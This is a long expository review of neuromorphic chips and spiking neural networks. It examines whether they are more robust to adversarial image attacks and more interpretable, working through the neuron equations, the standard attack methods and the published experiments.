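# Neuromorphic and brain-inspired computing as a source of robustness and interpretability in AI systems

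## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and what is claimed for them

Neuromorphic computing is the design of chips, sensors and algorithms modelled on nervous systems. A nerve cell, or neuron, receives electrical signals from its neighbours through junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. When the combined signal crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike. According to Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts, similar to a light bulb. The artificial neural networks behind present-day AI also use simple units joined by weighted connections, but they leave out most other features of the brain, some of which neuromorphic engineers try to restore.

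Most researchers who build spiking networks and neuromorphic chips do so to save energy. Some also claim that brain-like networks are harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs and easier for people to understand, both of which bear on AI safety. These claims depend on which brain-like feature is meant, and the literature is often vague about which one.

### Four things that share a name

A spiking neural network (SNN) is a mathematical model whose units accumulate input over time and send all-or-nothing spikes when they cross a threshold. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU) can simulate an SNN, just as it can run a conventional artificial neural network (ANN), whose units pass on continuous values instead of spikes.

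Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and synapses, usually by computing only when spikes arrive and by keeping memory beside the processing circuits. Most of the well-known chips are digital. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes Intel's Loihi 2 as a digital research processor, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Akida, from the Australian company BrainChip, as fully digital. A digital chip gives the same answers as an exact simulation of the network it runs, so any resistance to attacks on its inputs comes from the network rather than the chip.

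Analogue in-memory computing is a different kind of hardware, which stores each of the network's weights as the electrical conductance of a cell in a memory grid. A voltage on a row drives a current through each cell in proportion to its conductance, the currents add up along each column, and the column's total is the weighted sum that a layer of the network needs. The multiplication happens in the memory itself, with some physical noise because conductances vary from cell to cell and drift over time. The grid doesn't require spikes and multiplies continuous values just as well. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of security problems, makes the same distinction, describing spiking networks as a computational model and in-memory computing as a hardware approach that can support them.

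Some brain-inspired designs do not use spikes. Researchers give a conventional network some feature of the brain, such as the layout of the visual cortex, or train it to match recordings of brain activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a long roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One of its proposals, which does not require spikes, is to build models of animal sensory systems, work out what makes them robust, and apply that to AI.

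Real systems mix these. IBM's NorthPole chip, for example, keeps memory close to the processing but is not strictly a spiking chip. Some definitions mix them too. In *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024), Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares Barranco define neuromorphic computing by its physical hardware, then give spiking networks as a very good example of it. This mixing matters little for questions of energy but a good deal for questions of robustness, because an experiment in which noisy conductances weaken an attack is not evidence about spikes, and a result on a simulated spiking network is not evidence about analogue chips.

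### Energy as the motive, and the chips of 2026

Spiking networks are meant to save energy. In a conventional network, every unit multiplies a high-precision number by a weight, whether or not anything of interest has happened. A spike is simply a 1, so the multiplication reduces to reading the weight from memory, and a silent neuron uses almost no energy. Keeping the weights next to the circuits that use them also reduces data movement, which *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) treats as the main problem of ordinary computers. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and the start-up Unconventional AI also aim to save energy, and neither offers safety as the reason for their work. *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Tan wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new and possibly neuromorphic architecture,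 with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in its seed round to cut the energy of AI computing a thousandfold, according to *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* (최, 2026).

Neuromorphic hardware exists but is still marginal in AI. One Loihi 2 chip holds up to a million neurons, and Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 of these chips to reach 1.15 billion. Researchers have run a model of the whole fruit-fly brain, some 140,000 neurons, on twelve Loihi 2 chips. According to figures collected by Katti and colleagues, Loihi 2 performs about 15 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre GPU. However, a single H100 performs more than a hundred times as many operations per second in total. HERMES, IBM's analogue in-memory chip, is more energy-efficient than the H100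 in its low-precision mode but less efficient in its high-precision mode. A newer in-memory chip from Peking University stores and processes data in one array of phase-change memory cells. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reported that it was used to model brain structures in real time. BrainChip already sells a processor for cameras and sensors.

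According to Katti and colleagues, the main obstacles for the digital chips are software, training and a shortage of tasks that suit spikes. They expect the chips to be used in robots, sensors and other small devices. The Dutch outlet IO+ reported in *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026) that the research centre imec's first spiking chips were very efficient but of limited use, so its newer designs combine neuromorphic parts with more general ones. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* says that nobody has shown a high-volume application in which neuromorphic computing beats the alternatives.

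### The spiking neuron

The standard simple unit of a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its ancestry goes back to 1907, when the French physiologist Louis Lapicque passed currents through the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch. As Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, tell it, Lapicque concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a circuit with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, through which the charge leaks away. Cut into discrete time steps, the model becomes two short rules, given here in the form that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, use:

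V(t+1) = λ·R(V(t)) + (1 − λ)·I(t+1)

s(t+1) = 1 if V(t+1) exceeds V_th, and 0 otherwise

V is the membrane potential, the neuron's running total, and t counts the time steps. I is the input, a weighted sum of the signals from the previous layer. The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total is kept at each step; the rest leaks away. V_th is the threshold, and s is the output, a spike or no spike. R is the reset function, which returns 0 if the neuron has just fired and V(t) otherwise. Some designs use a softer reset, which subtracts the threshold and keeps any surplus.

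With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 1.5, a neuron that starts at zero reaches a potential of 0.75 after one step and 1.125 after two. This crosses the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets to zero, and it spikes on every second step. An input of 1.6 gives the same output. With a steady input of 0.9, the potential approaches 0.9 and the neuron never spikes.

### Getting a network of them to learn

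Spiking networks are awkward to train because a neuron spikes only when its potential reaches a threshold. Conventional training uses gradient descent, which computes how much the network's error (the loss) would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This computation multiplies derivatives along the chain from the output back to the weight. On either side of the threshold, a small change in the potential doesn't change the neuron's output, so the derivative is zero. Exactly at the threshold the output jumps, and the derivative is infinite or undefined. A zero anywhere in the chain makes the whole product zero, so the gradient gives no direction for adjusting the weight.

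A surrogate gradient gets round this with a substitution. When the network computes its answer, the hard threshold stays in place and the neurons really do spike. When the algorithm works backwards to find the gradients, it replaces the derivative of the spike by that of a smooth function. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) gave an early general account of the method. A common choice comes from the arctangent:

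g(x) = α / (2·[1 + (παx/2)²]), where x = V − V_th

This derivative is largest at the firing threshold and shrinks for neurons further from it, with α setting the width of the peak. A narrower peak approximates the true spike more accurately, but passes a signal to fewer neurons because the derivative is almost zero for most of them.

Surrogate gradients work well in practice, but theory only partly explains why. Eshraghian and colleagues, whose software uses an arctangent surrogate by default, admit to having "no idea why it works so well". *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) provides a theoretical basis for surrogate gradients in networks whose neurons fire at random with a probability that depends on their potential, but it also shows that they are generally not the gradients of any substitute loss. Gradient-based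 attacks on spiking networks also rely on surrogates. If the surrogate is a poor guide, an attack may fail even though inputs that would fool the network exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

Training with surrogate gradients from the start is called direct training. The usual alternative is conversion, in which engineers train a conventional network and then turn it into a spiking one by treating each continuous value as a firing rate or a spike time. Conversion lets them use the advances made in conventional deep learning, and Eshraghian and colleagues judged it better for classifying still images from harder datasets. But the converted network only approximates the original and typically needs many time steps, which reduces the energy saved. Some researchers convert a network first and then train it further with spikes.

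A still image contains no spikes, so the network's designer must also choose how to feed it in. Rate coding represents a brighter pixel with more spikes within a time window, often at random moments. Time-to-first-spike coding represents it with an earlier spike. Delta modulation sends a spike only when a value has changed by enough, which is also how each pixel in an event camera signals changes in brightness. Direct coding feeds the raw pixel value into the first layer at every time step, without first converting it to spikes. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting ordinary data into spikes nearly always loses information and accuracy. The choice of coding also affects any robustness test, because under direct coding an attacker's altered pixel values reach the first layer unchanged.

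### Fooling a network on purpose

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Formally, the attacker starts with an input x whose correct label is y and looks for

x′ = arg max L(f_θ(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is the loss, which is large when the network's answer is far from y. The attacker wants the x′ that makes the loss as large as possible. The condition on the right keeps x′ close to the original. In it, ε is the perturbation budget, the maximum size of the change, and p specifies how that size is measured. The most common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single value. A typical ε for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

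Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If this moves a pixel outside the allowed range, PGD resets it to the nearest allowed value. It repeats these steps between five and several hundred times. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial image exists, because the search may have stopped too early or followed bad gradients.

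How much the attacker knows about the model makes a large difference. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs. A transfer attack uses adversarial examples built on a different model, which often work on the target too.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the algorithm first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked inputs correctly:

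min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

The inner maximization searches for the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. The network therefore trains only on attacks as strong as that search can find. Wang and colleagues note that work on spiking networks commonly stops the search after 5 to 10 rounds of PGD.

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in two ways that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs, usually only those the network classified correctly before the attack, that the attack causes it to misclassify. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is 40% and the attack success rate is 50%. Both numbers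 depend on the attack and its budget, so they are hard to interpret unless those are reported too.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a mechanism

"Interpretable" also needs care, because it can refer to explaining a single decision or explaining how the network works. Attribution methods explain single decisions by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image of a handwritten 7, such a method might highlight the pixels of the top stroke. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations, such as which units respond to a horizontal stroke and how later units use that response. It aims to show from these what the network is likely to do with new images.

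Mineault and colleagues place interpretability under what they call assurance, the ability to verify that an AI system works as intended. For that purpose, understanding a network's mechanism is far more useful than explaining its individual outputs. A correct explanation of why a network read one digit as a 7 doesn't show how it will read the next one, and even a million such explanations cover only the inputs that someone tested.

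### The two claims

The claim about robustness starts from an analogy with people. A person who sees a cat in a photograph still sees a cat when each pixel shifts by a few shades. Mineault and colleagues call humans an attractive model for AI safety partly because they perform robustly in conditions far from anything they have met before. If this robustness comes from the way brains are built, copying the right feature might reproduce some of it. A more specific intuition about spiking networks is that a neuron that either fires or stays silent does not respond to a change too small to carry it across its threshold, as when the input to the neuron above rose from 1.5 to 1.6.

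The strong form of the claim is intrinsic robustness, which comes from the architecture or hardware alone, without robust training, and persists against an attacker who knows the design. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) cites two papers whose titles refer to the "inherent" robustness of spiking networks. Other writers mean something weaker by the same word. *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025) credits neuromorphic systems with a biological sort of resilience to noise and faulty parts. Eshraghian and colleagues report that spiking networks suffer less than conventional ones when engineers reduce their weights to a single bit. Tolerance of noise, faults and rounding errors is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker, who looks for the network's weakest point.

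Specialists in spiking networks disagree about how far the strong claim holds. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) attributes greater robustness to sparse gradients, which weaken the signal an attacker can follow but also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. That would help against an attacker who relies on those gradients, but perhaps not against one who finds a better method. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the robustness of these networks "remains significantly constrained". It blames neurons that sit close to their threshold, where a tiny disturbance can flip them, although the threshold can absorb small disturbances in neurons further from it.

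The claim that spiking networks are easier to understand rests on a simpler intuition. A spike is a discrete event with a sender and a time, and a sparse network produces few spikes, so one might hope to trace a decision back through the spikes that caused it. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) did something close to this in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. They expressed the activity of a small spiking network as a set of yes-or-no causal relations, then used logic solvers to find pixels that explain its classification of a handwritten digit. Unlike SHAP, a popular attribution method, their method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels. However, it explains only single decisions, and they tested it on MNIST, a dataset of small images of digits that is among the easiest in image recognition.

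An obvious worry is that spiking networks become harder to understand as they grow. *Causal pieces* (2025) divides the possible inputs and weights of a spiking network into regions. Within each region, the same neurons and synapses cause the output spikes, so the causes are easy to trace. But the number of regions can grow enormously as the network gains layers, and understanding the whole network requires dealing with all of them. The same paper calls it an open question whether spike-based models have any advantage over conventional ones.

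## How spiking neurons and spike codes may absorb small input changes

If a spiking neuron fires at the same moments for inputs of 1.5 and 1.6, the difference between them is lost. Researchers have proposed several explanations of robustness based on this effect and on related features of spiking networks: the leak, the small number of time steps, the randomness of some spike codes, and the timing of spikes. All of these features can hide a small change in the input, but most can also amplify it.

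### One neuron under a small disturbance

The LIF neuron described earlier, with λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a reset to 0, is simple enough to work out in full. Under a constant input I, its potential n steps after a reset is

V_n = I·(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

and it fires at the first step where V_n exceeds 1. An input of 1.6 gives 0.8 and then 1.2. An input of 1.7 gives 0.85 and then 1.275. Both produce a spike on every second step, so the change of 0.1 vanishes, and no later layer can recover it.

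Lowering the input from 1.34 to 1.32 does change the spike count. At 1.34, the neuron's potential reaches 0.67 and then 1.005, just over the threshold, so the neuron again spikes on every second step. At 1.32, the potential reaches 0.66, 0.99 and then 1.155, so the neuron spikes only on every third step. Over twelve steps, the count falls from six spikes to four, a drop of a third, although the input changed by only a fifth as much as in the earlier case, where the output stayed the same.

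The neuron's full response to constant inputs is a staircase:

| Constant input | Width of the range | The neuron fires | Spikes in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | unlimited | every step | 12 |
| 1.333 to 2 | 0.667 | every second step | 6 |
| 1.143 to 1.333 | 0.190 | every third step | 4 |
| 1.067 to 1.143 | 0.076 | every fourth step | 3 |
| 1 to 1.067 | 0.067 | every fifth step or less often | 2 or fewer |
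| 1 or below | – | never | 0 |

Conventional networks usually use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. While its input stays positive, a ReLU passes on a change of 0.02 unchanged. The spiking neuron's firing rate fell from one half to one third, more than eight times the change in its input.

A threshold hides some input changes and magnifies others, depending on how close the neuron already is to a point where its output jumps. Random noise pushes a neuron past such a point only by chance, whereas an attacker with accurate gradients can search for neurons that are close to one. According to *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, these neurons set the upper limit on how strong an attack on the whole network can be, so some training methods try to move them away from the threshold.

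The effect is stronger beyond the first layer, where neurons receive whole spikes as input. A small disturbance either disappears within a layer or reaches the next as an extra, missing or shifted spike. This change is multiplied by the full weight of the connection, so the disturbance is no longer small.

### The first claims of inherent robustness

An early large comparison found mixed results for spiking networks. In *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019) trained three versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The conventional version classified 89.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.6% for a spiking network converted from a conventional one and 87.1% for a spiking network trained directly.

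The main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD. It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

In the white-box test with ε = 8/255, the conventional network lost 27.8 points of accuracy, while the spiking networks lost more, 43.5 points for the converted one and 35.5 for the directly trained one. The spiking networks did better than the conventional one in a multi-step attack that pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class, and in black-box tests that used the same images, made on a separate model, for all three networks. Sharmin and colleagues suggested that the randomness of the spikes might explain the black-box result.

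To attack a spiking network, the team copied its weights into a conventional network of the same shape, fed that network the average firing rates of the inputs, and computed gradients there instead of through the spikes. The resulting attacks were still strong. When the team raised ε from 8/255 to 64/255 in the attack towards a chosen class, the directly trained spiking network's accuracy loss grew from 6 to 22 points with images made on a conventional network, and from 6 to 50 points with images made from the weights of another spiking network.

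A year later, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) made a firmer claim in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*. They compared conventional networks, converted spiking networks, and converted spiking networks trained further with surrogate gradients, using CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For the white-box attacks, they now computed surrogate gradients through each spiking network itself, back to its first layer, and treated the input spikes as if they were their average rate. For the black-box attacks, they took gradients from a separately trained conventional network of the same design as the target. The table gives robust accuracy under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, with "trained further" marking the networks that had the extra training.

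| Network and dataset | Attack | Conventional | Converted | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | white-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | black-box | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

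The white-box results are hard to interpret as evidence of robustness. Every CIFAR-10 network scored below 5%, whereas random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. On CIFAR-100, the conventional network did best. In the black-box rows, the spiking networks with further training had an advantage of 1 to 7 points, but a second black-box PGD test of VGG5 in the same paper gave 4.7% for the conventional network, 11.6% for the converted one and 9.7% for the one trained further. The converted network did best in that test, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion, and scores differed between the two tests by about as much as the claimed gains.

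Attacks made from spiking networks were stronger than those made from conventional networks in the 2019 paper, but weaker in the 2020 paper. In the later tests, a conventional VGG5 kept 18.9% accuracy on FGSM images made on another conventional network and 31.3% on images made on a spiking network. The architectures also differed between the papers, so the cause isn't certain, but the new way of computing gradients is an obvious candidate. If surrogate gradients produced weaker attacks, they also made the spiking networks look more robust than they were in the white-box test. Sharmin and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the white-box comparison depends on the relative strengths of the attacks.

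They attributed the robustness partly to the shape of the neuron's response. They passed a clean image and its attacked copy through a layer of ReLUs and a layer of LIF neurons, then compared the outputs. The difference between the two images' outputs was 0.6 after the ReLUs and 0.3 after the LIF neurons. This demonstrates absorption directly, but the evidence is limited. The test measures only the disturbance, so a layer that dimmed the whole image would also score well. The staircase above also implies that other inputs could give the opposite result.

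El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, asked whether spiking networks are robust regardless of their settings. They trained spiking versions of LeNet-5, a small, old convolutional network, on the MNIST digits with different firing thresholds and time windows (the number of steps for which the network receives the image). They then attacked each spiking network directly with white-box PGD.

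Robustness depended heavily on the threshold and window. A network with a threshold of 0.75 and a window of 72 steps started at 97% accuracy and lost only 6% of it at ε = 1, while another, with a threshold of 0.25 and a window of 56, fell from 95% to 8%. At the best setting, a threshold of 1 and a window of 48, El-Allami and colleagues report up to 85% higher robustness than a conventional LeNet-5. With a threshold of 2.25 and a window of 56, the spiking network was less robust than the conventional one.

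A higher threshold didn't consistently help, as it should have if the threshold simply absorbed disturbances. One reason is that a threshold matters only relative to the neuron's incoming weights, which training adjusts. Doubling the threshold and all those weights leaves the neuron's spikes unchanged. But it does change the surrogate gradient, which shrinks as the absolute distance between the potential and the threshold grows. A different threshold can therefore alter how well the network learns and how good the attacker's gradients are, without making the network any better at absorbing disturbances.

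The attack budgets in this experiment also raise doubts about its results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, so no classifier could withstand it. If the pixels had the usual MNIST normalisation, ε = 1 is about 31% of the range from black to white, and ε = 1.5 is about 46%, which is enough to turn a digit almost uniformly grey. If an undefended network stays above 80% accuracy under such an attack, this is more likely due to a poor attack than to the network's robustness.

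### Leak and short time windows

When an input varies over time, the leak limits how long a disturbance can affect the neuron. With λ = 0.5, only an eighth of a one-step disturbance remains three steps later. But in a still image, the attacker's change is present at every step along with the picture, so the leak reduces both.

For still images, Sharmin and colleagues offer another argument, in their 2020 paper, based on how often neurons fire. Their version of the LIF neuron adds the input at full strength, V(t+1) = λ·V(t) + input. If r is the threshold divided by a constant input, the potential reaches the threshold after n steps, where

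1/n = log λ / log[rλ − (r − 1)]

If the input is one fifth of the threshold (r = 5), a neuron without a leak fires every fifth step. With λ = 0.95 the formula gives n = 5.6, so the neuron fires every sixth step, and with λ = 0.9 it gives 6.6, so the neuron fires every seventh. At λ = 0.8 the neuron never fires, because the leak balances the input as the potential nears the threshold. More leak means fewer spikes, which the paper equates with more robustness.

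This last step is doubtful as a general rule, because a missing spike is as much a change as an extra one. But a neuron with a leak, unlike one without, has a range of weak inputs that never make it spike, however long they last. The range covers inputs up to 1% of the threshold at λ = 0.99 and up to 5% at λ = 0.95. A disturbance that stays within this range has no effect on that neuron.

In the experiment, a VGG5 network trained with λ = 0.95 kept 3 to 6 points more accuracy under FGSM and PGD than networks with less leak, while clean accuracy varied by about 2 points. The attacks used gradients from a conventional VGG5, so the test measures how well attacks transfer from that network. An attacker who used the leaky network's own gradients might do better. The leak makes a neuron's output depend on when spikes arrive as well as how many there are. The paper suggests that the leak also makes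 the response "nondeterministic", but this is incorrect because an LIF neuron always gives the same output for the same spike train.

A short time window has a similar effect because it makes the output coarse. A neuron that runs for T steps can send at most T spikes, and often only some of the possible counts occur. Over three steps, the worked neuron can send only 0, 1 or 3 spikes under a constant input. It sends one spike for an input of either 1.32 or 1.34, so a later layer that only counts spikes would receive the same count for both. With a fourth step, the counts become one for 1.32 and two for 1.34.

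Sharmin and colleagues trained VGG5 spiking networks with windows of 50 to 150 steps and attacked them with FGSM images generated from a conventional network. Cutting the window from 150 steps to 50 raised robust accuracy by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. Even shorter windows lowered clean accuracy further. Converted networks, which ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, hardly gained from a shorter window, because spike counts over so many steps closely follow the original brightness.

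Rounding the pixels to 4 brightness levels instead of 16 before turning them into spikes did raise the converted networks' robust accuracy, from about 21% to about 28%. Rounding needs no spikes, though, and a conventional network can do it just as well. With four levels, neighbouring levels are a third of the brightness range apart. As with the earlier staircase, a shift of 8/255 therefore leaves most pixels unchanged but moves those near a boundary by about ten times the shift. The paper lists input rounding among earlier defences and says that counter-attacks had defeated most of them.

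### Random spikes

Poisson coding, the common random form of rate coding, draws a new random number between 0 and 1 for every pixel at every time step and sends a spike if the pixel's brightness, on the same scale, exceeds that number. A pixel of brightness 0.7 spikes on about 70% of the steps. The number of spikes varies between presentations of the same image, and this variation may mask a small change in brightness.

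The evidence that Poisson coding helps comes mostly from comparisons with direct coding. Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, describe rate-coded networks as more robust than directly coded ones but less accurate on clean inputs, and name the noise added by the coding as a key reason. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RSC-SNN*, report that in earlier experiments Poisson-coded networks did better under attack than conventional ones, though their advantage shrank as the number of steps grew, while directly coded networks did worse than conventional ones. If so, spiking neurons alone do not explain the advantage, because directly coded networks have the same neurons.

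Wu and colleagues go further and argue that Poisson coding is conceptually equivalent to randomised smoothing, an established defence for conventional networks. Randomised smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier f and builds a new one, g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if someone added random noise to the input again and again:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

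If the classifier f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", a slight change to the photograph alters that share only a little, so "cat" remains the majority label.

The case for treating Poisson coding and randomised smoothing as equivalent is that both produce a noisy input whose mean is the original image x. On CIFAR images, the two kinds of noisy input are also similar by a standard measure. But randomised smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every pixel, while under Poisson coding a pixel's variance at each step is x(1 − x), which is largest for mid-grey and zero for pure black or white. Most of the pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so Poisson coding adds no noise to most of the picture. An attack also changes the Poisson noise, because changing a pixel's brightness changes its variance. Wu and colleagues derive this difference in variance and use it to argue for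 their own method, which replaces the Poisson spikes with Gaussian noise. Matching means are weak evidence for their claim that the inherent robustness of spiking networks comes from Poisson coding.

A rough calculation shows why input noise alone can't protect a network from attack. Averaged over 10 steps, a mid-grey pixel under Poisson coding has a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the usual attack budget of 0.031. But a unit in the network adds up many pixel values. Suppose it adds all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image, with weights of +1 or −1. The attacker picks the sign of each change to match the weight, so the changes add up to about 96. The random errors mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of at most about 9, so the attack's effect is more than ten times as large as the noise. Any lasting benefit probably comes from training, since a network that learns from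 noisy images has to rely less on patterns of tiny changes.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues compared drawing the Gaussian noise once per image with drawing it afresh at every time step. The single draw gave more robustness but reduced clean accuracy more, as expected, because fresh noise partly averages out over the steps. One version of their network, a VGG-5 on CIFAR-10, classified 78.67% of images correctly when they were clean and 58.94% under PGD attack. When the attacker averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, robust accuracy fell from 58.94% to 48.93%, so part of the higher figure came from noise in the attacker's gradients.

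### Spike timing and stopping early

A network that uses each spike's arrival time can let the important information in first and then stop, a defence that a plain count of spikes does not permit.

Stopping early works because small disturbances need time to build up. For example, a neuron might have no leak, keep its surplus after each spike, have a threshold of 1, and receive 0.51 at every step. If an attacker raises the input to 0.53, the spikes are identical for the first 16 steps. The extra 0.02 per step accumulates until step 17, when the disturbed neuron fires and the undisturbed one does not. A network that answers at step 16 does not receive that spike. The extra spike would come sooner for an input closer to a multiple of the threshold, so the protection varies from neuron to neuron.

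Time-to-first-spike coding also ranks inputs by importance. In a simple version described in *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network*, a pixel of brightness P, on a scale from 0 to 255, spikes once, at time 255 − P, so brighter pixels spike earlier. If the network stops at time 100, pixels dimmer than 155 do not affect its decision. An attacker who brightens a pixel from 90 to 98 moves its spike from time 165 to 157, which is still too late to count. But brightening a pixel from 150 to 158 moves its spike from 105 to 97, so the pixel can now influence the decision. The cut-off is another threshold, and an attacker who knows where it is can concentrate on pixels whose brightness is close to it.

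That paper also describes the code as highly sensitive to noise, because each value depends on a single spike. With rate coding, by contrast, one lost or delayed spike among dozens barely changes the value. A timing code may therefore resist an attack on the image but be more vulnerable to faults in the hardware that carries the spikes.

Ding, Yu and colleagues studied the link between spike timing and robustness in *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (2023). In *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), the same four researchers treat processing information over time as a key source of robustness and build a method around it. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of spikes, with the information most important to the task placed early. The network then gives its answer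 before the sequence ends, which they call early-exit decoding, so later disturbances have less influence.

A network trained to use the whole sequence would probably perform poorly if the sequence were cut short, which is one reason to change the training as well. Ding and colleagues use training algorithms designed around the timing of spikes and how later spikes depend on earlier ones. Because an encoding that favours robustness may reduce accuracy on ordinary images, they also combine several encodings into what they call fusion encoding, which is meant to balance robustness with accuracy and to cover different kinds of attack.

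According to the research group's summary, the method is energy-efficient and up to twice as robust as conventional networks on datasets such as CIFAR-10. The summary omits the attack, its budget and the model that supplied the gradients, and a ratio can mislead when the starting point is low. In the 2020 white-box test, Sharmin's VGG5 scored 3.8%, more than double its conventional counterpart's 1.8%, but the gain was only 2 percentage points, whereas doubling a robust accuracy of 30% would add 30.

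The design has an advantage over the earlier claims because it doesn't assume that spiking alone makes a network robust. It relies on deliberate choices of encoding, exit time and training, so it should be judged by how well it withstands attacks designed with the encoding and exit time in mind.

### Sparse gradients and the price in accuracy

Another possible explanation is that sparse gradients make it harder for an attacker to find the right change to make. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* links sparse gradients to greater robustness and lower clean accuracy. Its experiments used SEW-ResNets, which are deep spiking networks with shortcut connections between layers, and no robust training. The attacker ran seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 with surrogate gradients from the network under attack.

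The largest of these networks, the undefended SEW-ResNet50, kept 40.55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The best figure the paper quotes for SNN-RAT, a method that trains spiking networks against attacks, is 22.71%. On clean images, which are most of what a classifier processes, SEW-ResNet50 was about 19 points less accurate, at 73.34% compared with 92.69% for SNN-RAT.

To test whether sparse gradients were responsible, the researchers replaced the networks' max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, so during backpropagation the gradient flows only to that value and every other position in the patch gets zero. Average pooling keeps the mean of the patch, so each position gets a share of the gradient. With average pooling, SEW-ResNet50's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.26 points, to 33.29%, and its clean accuracy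 rose by 1.94 points, to 75.28%. The smaller SEW-ResNet18 lost 8.61 points under PGD and gained 1.98 on clean images. Accuracy under PGD also fell, and clean accuracy rose, on CIFAR-100 and on a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera.

The paper attributes the trade-off to the chain of derivatives behind each gradient. An attacker uses one gradient to decide how to change the image, and the training algorithm uses another to update the first layer's weights. Both gradients pass through the same later layers, so a zero derivative in those layers removes information from both. This leaves the attacker with a less informative gradient, but it also means the network was trained on less informative gradients.

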